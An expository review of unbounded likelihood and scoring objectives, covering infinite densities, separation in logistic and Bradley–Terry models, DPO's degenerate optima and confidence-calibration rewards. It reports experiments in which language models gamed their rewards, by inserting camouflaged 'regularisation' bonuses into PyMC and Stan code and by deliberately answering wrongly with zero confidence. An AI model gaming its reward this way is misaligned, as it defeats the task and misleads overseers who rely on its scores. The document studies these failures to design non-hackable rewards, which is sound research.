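The check can miss infinite densities because, as with the hard-coded spike, a total mass of 1 doesn't limit the density of any single data set. Suppose a program draws a standard deviation evenly between 0 and 1, then scores *y* under a bell curve centred on 0 with that standard deviation. Its total mass is 1, but its density at *y* = 0 is infinite. Karwowski and colleagues allow such programs in their theory because their likelihoods are finite for almost every data set.

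### Three coin flips in PyMC

In their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic modelling. For each prompt, they drew a coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, generated three flips with it, and scored all the programs for that prompt on the same flips. The reward was the log marginal likelihood, which they estimated by simulation. Code that didn't run received a failure reward.

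They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the baseline is the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt. Each step used five prompts with 160 programs each, or 800 in total. They did not use a KL penalty, which is usually added to discourage the model from moving away from the original. The two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps.

Every five steps, the researchers ran five to ten programs on all eight possible outcomes and added up each program's likelihoods. They flagged a program if its sum fell outside roughly 0.95 to 1.05, a range that allows for some simulation error.

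| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Valid programs with a `Potential` term | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the reward ceiling of +20 | 5 | 12 |
| Highest failure rate in any one mass check | 12.5% | 20% |

`Potential` is a PyMC construct that adds any expression to the model's log-probability. It has legitimate uses, but a program can also use it to add a bonus to its own score. Every program with a reward above +3 nats contained such a bonus. Read as log-probabilities, the outliers' scores of +7 to +20 nats would give one sequence of flips a probability between about 1,100 and 485 million.

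Only 106 of the 34,564 valid programs scored above 0, and most programs with a `Potential` term did not. In a follow-up audit of 108 positive scores (the 106 and two from interrupted steps), the researchers found evidence of a wrong total mass in 86 and could not resolve the other 22. Some of those 22 programs may have the correct total mass and an estimated score that landed slightly above 0.

The failure rates in the last row of the table come from tiny samples, so they are less alarming than they sound. The 12.5% is one program in eight, and the 20% is at most two in ten. A larger check of six runs without safeguards flagged 11 of 961 programs, or 1.1%. Neither the table nor the larger check shows likelihood hacking taking over within 30 steps.

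To gauge how much of this the training caused, Karwowski and colleagues compare the trained model with seven untrained ones. An automatic classifier flagged 11 of the untrained models' 1,400 programs (0.8%) as suspected exploits, whereas `Potential` terms appeared in 4.6% of the valid programs in the first run and 3.6% in the second. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct was not among the seven, and the 0.8% is a share of all programs, while the other two rates are shares of valid programs and count a construct that may be harmless.

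The timing also suggests that the model hardly needed training to find the exploits. One program earned +7.62 nats at step 0, and another reached the ceiling at step 1. At a base rate of 0.8%, a batch of 800 programs would contain about six exploits before any learning. The prompt also made the exploits easier to find by listing the exploitable constructs as allowed.

So the experiment shows that a small model readily writes programs with illegitimate rewards, which GRPO can then reinforce. It is weaker evidence that training made these programs more common. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the same model's rate at the first and last training steps, measured by the mass check on a large sample.

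### What the bonuses looked like

The constant of 9.21 nats comes from a program written at step 2 of the first run, which scored +8.39. Most of the other bonuses depended on the heads probability *p*. One program added

−10 × log(|*p* − 0.5| + 0.000001)

under the label "regularisation". A real regulariser discourages extreme parameter values, usually by subtracting from the score. This term adds at least 6.9 nats for every possible *p*, and about 138 nats when *p* is exactly 0.5. Another program added −10 × log *p*, with a similar tiny correction, and called it "bias_prior". It is worth 6.9 nats at *p* = 0.5 and 69 nats at *p* = 0.001, and the program hit the +20 ceiling.

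Karwowski and colleagues call these labels camouflage, and the labels could mislead a reviewer who skims the code. But they aren't evidence of concealment on their own, because ordinary modelling code also uses such names for `Potential` terms, and the model may have imitated that code.

Some exploits were harder to detect than an added constant. In two of the catalogued programs, the bonus depended on hidden variables and was close to zero at every draw the researchers examined, yet the programs scored about +10 nats. This can happen because the marginal likelihood averages the exponential of the bonus. Suppose the bonus is zero in 999 draws out of 1,000 and 14 nats in the remaining one. The average of the exponentials is about 1,200, so the program gains the logarithm of that, 7.1 nats, even though checking a single draw would almost always show a bonus of zero.

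One program looked worse than it was because it scored the flips twice and also added a bonus. The second scoring used a uniform distribution, whose log density is zero, so only the bonus changed the reward. Another program added log 4, or 1.39 nats, simply because there were three flips. A filter for impossible scores would have missed it because its total reward was −0.51.

In another program, the model computed the probability of heads from the flips themselves. In exact arithmetic, this gives every outcome a probability of 1, so the total mass is 8 and the reward is 0, the same as if the program had not scored the flips at all. Counting only rewards above 0 therefore misses some of the hacking.

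Karwowski and colleagues also ran the PyMC experiment on a regression task, where one exploit produced an improper prior. The program gave the noise level σ a half-Cauchy prior, which is proper but has a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. It then added log σ − 1 to the score, with a comment that this would "improve identifiability". Adding log σ multiplies the prior density by σ, so the area under the result equals the half-Cauchy's mean. That area is infinite, which makes the new prior improper.

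Seventeen programs reached the clamp at +20 nats. How much such a clamp weakens an exploit depends on the training method. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 159 programs score the same and one scores higher, that program's score is 12.6 standard deviations above the mean, whether its lead is 5 nats or 500, so the clamp does not change the size of the update. The clamp has more effect when a group contains several exploits, because it stops the most extreme one from scoring higher than the others.

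### Regression in Stan

A second experiment asked a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to write regression programs in Stan. Each task had one predictor *x*, one response *y*, eight training points and eight test points, with a noise standard deviation of 2.3. Each program had one free parameter, the coefficient β.

Karwowski and colleagues designed this reward more carefully. For each test point, they computed the program's log marginal likelihood on the training data plus that point, subtracted its log marginal likelihood on the training data alone, and then averaged the differences across test points. Any constant bonus appears in both terms and cancels, as does the height *c* of a flat prior on β.

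The subtraction does not remove bonuses that depend on the data. One exploit, found at epoch 88, contained no probability distribution. It computed the residuals, which are the gaps between *y* and the prediction β*x*, and added the sum of their squares to the score, so its reward rose as its predictions got worse. Ordinary regression subtracts a multiple of this sum. The program's reward was 1841.57, against an average of −2.86. A program given the true β and the noise level would average about −2.25.

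The test points did not protect against this exploit. Unlike a spike, it requires no knowledge of the data, because a β that predicts badly on the training points will usually predict badly on new ones too. A reward of 1,842 corresponds to missing a typical test point by about 43 units, in data with a noise level of 2.3.

Yet the policy never adopted the exploit, and settled instead on a small set of correct programs with ordinary scores. Programs that added squared residuals also appeared in batches 10 and 28, and other kinds of hacking in batches 66, 91 and 120. The share of program groups that contained a hack showed no clear trend. The estimated slope was slightly positive, but its 95% confidence interval included zero.

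Karwowski and colleagues point to a collapse in output diversity. By the end, only about 5% of the programs were distinct, not counting minor variations. A policy that keeps writing the same few programs rarely produces an exploit by chance, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy has written. The researchers caution that their records don't establish causation. They also didn't try the usual ways of keeping outputs varied, such as an entropy bonus or a buffer that replays rare successes. Either might have led to better honest programs, but a replay buffer that favours high rewards would also have kept replaying the squared-residual program.

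The reward ceiling, 50 nats here, may have contributed, since it would have reduced 1,842 to 50. The capped reward is still more than 50 nats above the average, so it's hard to believe that the exploit failed because its reward was too small.

One of the eight system prompts included an example that scored *y* twice and called it "a compact high-score pattern", so the policy may have been copying when it wrote similar programs. The example would have scored poorly, at about −14 nats per point even with the right β, because its bell curves had standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, far too narrow for this noise.

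## Best values at infinity: separated data and preference rewards

With yes-or-no data and a normalised model, neither infinite densities nor likelihood hacking can occur. But the log-likelihood may still approach its upper bound of 0 only as a parameter goes to infinity, and then no finite parameter gives the best fit.

### A slope with no best value

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a number *x*. In its simplest form, the probability of label 1 is σ(*bx*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and *b* is the slope to be fitted. Suppose we observe *x* = −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The log-likelihood is

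−2 log(1 + exp(−*b*)) − 2 log(1 + exp(−2*b*))

| Slope *b* | Probability of label 1 at *x* = 1 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.77 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.014 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00009 |

A steeper slope always fits better, so the log-likelihood keeps rising towards 0. The slope goes to infinity while the likelihood stays below 1, which is the reverse of the Gaussian spike. The gains also shrink as the slope increases, whereas a spike's gains do not shrink as it narrows. Doubling the slope from 5 to 10 adds only 0.013 nats.

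Standard software may not report the problem. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes how the estimates keep growing while the log-likelihood flattens. The reported estimate then depends on the stopping rule. If each step adds 1 to the slope and the software stops when a step raises the log-likelihood by less than 0.0001 nats, it reports a slope of 11. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸ nats, it reports 20.

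Albert and Anderson worked out in 1984 exactly when this happens. The data are completely separated if some weighted sum of the predictors is positive for every observation with label 1 and negative for every observation with label 0. They are quasi-completely separated if the sum is zero for some observations and has the correct sign for all the others. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) recounts that no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists in either case, and that this can happen even with far fewer predictors than observations.

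Adding two observations at *x* = 0, one with each label, makes our example quasi-complete. Both have probability 0.5 whatever the slope, so the log-likelihood can't exceed −1.39. It still approaches that limit only as the slope goes to infinity. If the four original labels were 0, 1, 0 and 1 instead, no slope could separate them, and the likelihood would be highest at a slope of 0.42.

### Ten trials without a success

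The simplest case has no predictor. After ten trials and no successes, the likelihood of a success probability *p* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is highest at *p* = 0, the edge of its range. On the log-odds scale of logistic regression, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), *p* = 0 corresponds to minus infinity.

A true success rate of 10% produces ten failures in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures are poor evidence that success is impossible. But the model fitted to them gives success a probability of zero, so its log score is minus infinity if the eleventh trial succeeds. Averaging over a uniform prior instead gives success on that trial a probability of 1/12, so a success scores −2.5 nats. Separated data have the same problem because, as *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) points out, the limiting model allows only the data already observed.

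Maximum likelihood can also put a variance at its lower limit, zero. A hierarchical model treats each group's true average as a draw from a common distribution, and the estimated variance of that distribution is often exactly zero. This happens when the observed averages differ by no more than noise alone would explain. The fitted model then gives every group the same true average, although the true averages may well differ.

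### Strengths from wins and losses

The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, turns the results of pairwise contests into strengths. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, mention taste tests and sports leagues as uses. If *r* is the logarithm of an item's strength, the model is

probability that *i* beats *j* = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

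This is a logistic regression, so the data can be separated. Ford's 1957 condition for finite estimates is that the items cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every contest between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

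An item that always wins breaks the condition, because we can put it in one group and everything else in the other. Raising its strength always improves the fit, however many games the other items play among themselves. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) opens with a case in which A beats B in all five of their games. The estimated probability that A wins is then 1, even though a player who wins 80% of games against B would win all five 33% of the time. One fix is to add imaginary games to the data. With one extra win for each side, the estimate becomes 6/7 and the gap in *r* is 1.8.

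Small tournaments are usually separated. If three equally good players meet once each, there are eight equally likely sets of results. Six of them put the players in a strict order, which makes every estimated gap between them infinite. Only the two cycles, in which each player wins once, give finite estimates.

Butler and Whelan show that the data do not determine the probability that *i* beats *j* if no chain of wins connects the two in either direction.

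### Reward models and single judgements

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score *r*, by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of these choices. The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), a typical dataset has one judgement per pair, or at most a few. With only one judgement per pair, a model that could set every score freely would fit the data best by putting each winner infinitely far ahead of its loser, however slight the person's preference was.

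Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because all the answers share the same parameters. This sharing prevents separation only if the data contain conflicts that the model cannot fit. Even a linear reward model can fit every label, right or wrong, if it has at least as many features as there are comparisons and the feature differences between the compared answers are linearly independent. Neural reward models usually have far more parameters than there are comparisons.

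An infinite gap can also favour the worse answer. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the fitted reward puts it infinitely far above the best answer, and a policy trained to maximise this reward will choose it.

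A bounded likelihood can still produce an unbounded reward, because the scores that maximise the likelihood become the rewards in the next stage, and the likelihood doesn't limit their size.

In practice, developers stop training long before that. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's loss on test data can get worse after a single pass through the training data. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues update the labels as well as the model, replacing each hard label of 0 or 1 with a softer one based on the model's predictions. This limits the influence of pairs that people have compared only once.

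*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers of similar quality, which keeps the true log-odds moderate. This makes estimation easier but doesn't prevent separation, because when a pair is judged only once, one answer still receives 100% of the observed preferences.

### Why DPO drives the losing answer to zero

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. If π_ref is the reference policy, the best policy π gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

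π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

We can turn this around to express the reward in terms of the policy: *r*(*y*) equals β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry model. The constant cancels, and the fitted probability that the winner *w* beats the loser *l* becomes

σ(β*h*), where *h* = log(π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*))

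Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices under this formula. It is therefore a form of logistic prediction, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, and the best value of β*h* is infinite when a preference is certain.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain how this affects the policy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If people always prefer *w* to *l*, the gap in reward is infinite. Dividing it by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy gives *l* a probability of zero however strong the KL penalty is. The penalty can't prevent this because the penalty for dropping an answer is finite. If the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, the penalty for moving all the probability to one of them is 0.69β.

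This can happen even when the true preference is uncertain, as long as the observed judgements all agree. Azar and colleagues use a true preference of 80% as their example. With one judgement, the observed preference is always 100% for one side or the other, and three independent judgements are unanimous 52% of the time.

Fisch and colleagues prove the result for a whole dataset, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that every answer has its own free parameter. They conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate policy, but that training approaches it whatever the value of β. For a recorded choice to have a fitted probability of 99.3%, *h* must be 5/β, which is 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 0.01. A stronger penalty (a larger β) therefore gives the same loss at a smaller *h*, but the loss still keeps falling as *h* grows. The proof doesn't cover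 language models exactly, because their answers share parameters, but it does show that nothing in the objective itself stops the drift toward the degenerate policy.

A separate reward model gives some protection here. Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularise it, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO loses that protection because it skips the reward model.

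### IPO's finite target

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards the preference probability itself instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always counts for something. For a dataset of single judgements, IPO minimises the average of

(*h* − 1/(2β))²

The best value of *h* for a pair is now 1/(2β). If two answers start with probability 0.5 each and people always prefer the first, IPO gives the first answer a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal probability is 1 in all three cases.

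Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three answers, with one comparison per pair and all comparisons consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged to always choosing the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) identifies a drawback of IPO, which is that it sets the same target for every pair. An answer that is much better than its rival gets the same margin as one that is barely better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still builds one version of its training method on IPO, because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term.

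### When the winner's probability falls too

A finite target for *h* doesn't determine the two probabilities. Suppose both answers start at 10%. One policy raises the winner to 50% and cuts the loser to 1%, a ratio of 50. Another cuts the winner to 1% and the loser to 0.001%, a ratio of 1,000. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.52 for the first policy and 0.41 for the second, even though the second puts nearly 99% of its probability on answers that nobody has judged.

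Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the winner's probability likelihood displacement. It differs from separation because it can occur while *h* is still finite. They trained the small language model OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. They saw similar results with IPO.

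The same thing can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The winning and losing answers were often both refusals, and lowering the probability of the losing answer also lowered the winner's. Removing the pairs of answers with the most similar internal representations worked better than adding a term that rewards the winner's probability.

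Training always ends before any probability reaches zero, so what matters in practice is how much damage occurs before it stops. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using β = 0.01. They had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Passes through the data | DPO's win rate | SquaredPO's win rate |
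|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the winning answers whose probability fell during DPO's first pass through the data, 99.63% became less likely in each of the next three passes. We would expect this from an objective with no finite optimum, but the experiment doesn't distinguish that cause from ordinary overfitting, and it covers mainly one model and one dataset. Stopping after one pass avoided the damage, but the resulting model was hardly better than the original.

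Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability, so the effective penalty grows as the answer becomes less likely. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell in SquaredPO's first training pass, only 4.21% kept becoming less likely throughout training.

Under SquaredPO, the losing answer's best probability is still zero, but the incentive to approach zero is much weaker than under DPO. Once the fitted probability reaches 99.3%, the gradient is weak and further movement brings little gain. If β is 0.01 and the winner's probability stays where it started, DPO must make the loser less likely by a factor of about 10²¹⁷ to reach that point, which is 2 nats per token for a 250-token answer. SquaredPO needs a factor of about 107.

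### Restoring a finite optimum

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the answers that DPO leaves out. They split its loss into a part that rewards preferred answers and a part that keeps the policy near the reference. In practice, DPO computes the second part only on the judged pairs, so the loss doesn't change if both answers in a pair become less likely by the same factor. Their method, PRO, also includes all the unjudged answers in that part, grouped as a single answer, so the loss changes when probability shifts to them.

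Even then, a finite optimum may not exist. At the optimum in their analysis, the strength of the evidence for or against each answer must equal a term of size at most α/2, where α is the weight on the second part. If α is too small for the evidence, the best policy is again at infinity. PRO guarantees a finite optimum when the developer sets α properly, but DPO's β cannot guarantee one for one-sided pairs.

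Other methods limit the margin or the updates directly. Nvidia constrained the DPO loss with a reward margin for Nemotron-4, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the finite score differences of an explicit reward model, which restores the protection that DPO gave up if the reward model is itself well regularised. But *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

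Theorists also have to rule out infinite scores before they can prove much about DPO. Wills and colleagues assume that no true preference is completely certain, and for finite datasets they analyse models with clipped scores. If every score must lie between −5 and 5, the best fit to a single one-sided pair is the largest possible gap, 10, so the size of the estimate comes from the clipping range rather than the judgement.

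## Scores with no lower limit: stated confidence and reference answers

For discrete outcomes, the log score has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. This punishes confident mistakes harshly, but it is reasonable as long as the forecaster can't influence the outcome. A language model that states its confidence in its own answer can influence the outcome because it also chooses the answer, and it can make the outcome certain by answering wrongly on purpose.

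### When a wrong answer pays

The usual reward for question answering is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this treats a lucky guess the same as knowledge. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. When they added a reward for accurate confidence, the gap fell to 3 points and accuracy barely changed (62.1%, against 63.0% with the usual reward).

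Their confidence reward is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on forecasting. If *q* is the stated confidence, the score is −(1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The log score would be ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Both are proper scoring rules, so for any given answer the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is right, but they create different incentives for which answer to give.

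Suppose the model earns 1 for being right, plus the log score of its confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns ln 1, which is 0. An honest answer that has a chance *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, earns on average

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65. With the Brier score, the honest average is *p*², which is never negative.

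| Chance of being right | Honest reward, log score | Honest reward, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.27 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The log column has a valley, much like the Gaussian mixture. At a 50% chance of being right, getting slightly worse at the question lowers the reward, but giving up on it altogether raises the reward from −0.19 to 0. As with the spike, a policy can jump across the valley, because it only has to write a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero once for training to reinforce that response.

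### How large the reward for being right must be

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the expected value of their Brier-based reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that when confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

They also work out which other scores would do. Let λ be the reward for being right, and let *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) be the penalties that a proper score charges for confidence *q* when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The second property holds exactly when

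*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p* between 0 and 1

A right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one at every level of confidence. The proof shows that as *p* rises, the honest reward changes at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. If this difference is negative at any level of confidence, a model can increase its reward by becoming less accurate there.

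For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2*p*, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which goes to infinity as *p* approaches 0. With λ = 1 and a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns 1 − 4.6 = −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01, so the model gets a higher reward for being wrong. With λ = 10, wrong answers still earn more at confidences below about 0.005%, and no finite λ prevents this at every confidence.

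Later work has mostly stayed with the Brier score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) restates the theorem for a particular class of proper scoring rules, and *RL-ARC* (2026) again pairs a correctness reward with the Brier score.

### A toy task and a real one

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model learns the exploit during training. In each game, five options have unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws, then predicts the next one and states its confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of these games.

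When trained with the Brier score, the model predicted the next draw correctly 34.4% of the time. When trained with the log score, it answered −1, not one of the options, with confidence 0 in nearly every game. Its calibration was perfect even though its accuracy was zero, so anyone monitoring only calibration would have called the training a success. The result fits the formula, since an honest answer with a 34.4% chance of being right earns −0.30 under the log score.

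But the prompt allowed the model to output −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. The experiment therefore confirms that the incentive is strong enough to make this exploit a policy's dominant behavior, though it doesn't show whether a model would find it unprompted.

On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues saw no hacking. The log-trained model reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% with the Brier score, and its confidence was off by 7 points instead of 3. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. However, their test could have missed a model that had learned to give up only on questions with missing paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the training questions, but the 59.5% comes from test questions that still had both.

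### Non-hackable schemes

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, treat the problem more generally. They describe a reward scheme by two functions of the stated confidence *c*: *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if honest confidence earns the highest expected reward and if that reward rises with the chance of being right. (They also require *f* to rise and *g* to fall with confidence, but they prove that this follows from the honesty condition.)

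If we allow ties, a scheme with smooth *f* and *g* is non-hackable exactly when

*f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* ≤ 0 for every *c* between 0 and 1

and *f* is at least as large as *g* as *c* approaches 0. The equation makes honesty optimal. It comes from setting the slope of *p f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*) to zero at *c* = *p*. The condition at zero confidence keeps the model trying. Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises, a right answer that pays at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence does so everywhere.

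This gives a test for any proposed reward. One plus the log score fails, because *f* goes to minus infinity at zero confidence while *g* goes to 0. One plus the Brier score just passes, with both at 0. One plus twice the Brier score fails, with *f* at −1 and *g* at 0, and giving up then earns more than trying whenever the chance of being right is below one half. So a bounded score can be hackable too if the designer gives it too much weight, but a large enough reward for being right always fixes it, whereas no finite reward fixes the log score.

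Tan and colleagues also show how to build non-hackable schemes. They start from a quiz, proposed by Kalai and colleagues in 2026, that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least the threshold *t*. Suppose the model states its confidence once, and we use that to take many such quizzes with different thresholds on its behalf, answering whenever its confidence exceeds *t*. The weighted total of the quiz scores is a non-hackable scheme for any non-negative weights. Every non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from constants added to *f* and *g*.

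If the weights are equal for all thresholds, adding up the payoffs gives

*f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*)

Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid and credit it to earlier work by Wu and colleagues. (Weights of 2(1 − *t*), which favour the easier quizzes, give the Brier-based reward instead.) The hybrid has no lower limit. A wrong answer at 99% confidence earns −3.6, and one at 99.99% earns −8.2. This unlimited penalty for confident mistakes is safe because a right answer never earns less than 0, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to avoid right answers. The log score is hackable because it also has an unlimited penalty for right answers given with little confidence.

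The hybrid score has no lower limit, which makes models more cautious. If the true chance is 80%, stating 99% lowers expected reward by 0.41, while stating 61% lowers it by only 0.06. Under the Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04.

### Limiting the allowed confidences

Keeping confidences away from zero gives the log score a lower limit. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model states a whole number from 0 to 100, and the scoring code adds a half and divides by 101. The lowest possible confidence is then 1/202, or about 0.5%, so the log score of a right answer can't fall below −ln 202, or about −5.3.

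That floor is not enough, because a log score of −5.3 still outweighs the reward of 1 for a right answer. Tan and colleagues therefore also multiply the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less than 0, so the scheme is non-hackable over all the confidences the model can state.

The weight and the lowest allowed confidence depend on each other. If the lowest confidence were one in a million, the weight would have to be about 0.07. Since the required weight shrinks only with the logarithm of this floor, a designer can use quite a fine confidence scale. Tan and colleagues consider hacking unlikely in practice once the weight is below 0.1. They also note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described the same repair in 1966, as a "truncated logarithmic scoring system".

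### Hacking on ordinary datasets

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each of these rewards. They used HotpotQA, a modified version of HotpotQA with two sources per question removed at random, and two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The three middle columns split the results for modified HotpotQA by how many of the two relevant sources remained.

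| Reward | HotpotQA | Both remain | One remains | None remain | DeepMath, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| Plus log score | 64.7 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus twice the Brier score | 65.1 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Plus Brier score | 65.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 64.4 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 22.6 |
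| Plus 0.19 × log score | 65.4 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 40.6 |

The two hackable rewards reduced accuracy mainly on the harder questions. On modified HotpotQA, the log score reduced the number of right answers by 68% when both relevant sources remained and by 90% when neither did. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. When Tan and colleagues left out the reward for being right and used the log or Brier score alone, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every dataset.

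The theory also predicts fairly well on which datasets accuracy falls most. Averaged over difficulty levels, the model trained only for correctness gets about 68% of BigMath right, 66% of HotpotQA, 45% of DeepMath and 42% of modified HotpotQA. Giving up has a higher expected reward when accuracy is below 65% with the log score and below 50% with the doubled Brier score. Both rewards greatly reduced accuracy on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, which are below both thresholds, and reduced it by less than six points on the other two datasets. The policy seems to learn mostly one habit for a whole dataset. On the hardest third of BigMath, where the model trained only for correctness gets just 32% right, giving up would have raised the log-trained model's expected reward a lot, but that model still got 27% right.

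Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than hacking. The hybrid is provably non-hackable, yet it lost 17 points on the DeepMath problems in the table. The "Unknown" answers are therefore better evidence of hacking than the accuracy figures alone.

This result also conflicts with the earlier one. Damani and colleagues used a similar mix of complete and incomplete questions, but their log-trained model still got 59.5% of the complete ones right, compared with 20.2% for Tan and colleagues' model. The models differed in size and prior training, and the two groups graded answers differently. Evidently, not every model will hack a hackable reward. But the repaired log score lowers accuracy by almost nothing, so there is little reason to risk using the unrepaired one.

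### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

The lack of a lower limit has a different effect when the model can't choose which answer is scored. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let a model write its reasoning, then reward it with the logarithm of the probability that it would give the dataset's reference answer. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, because the reference answer is fixed.

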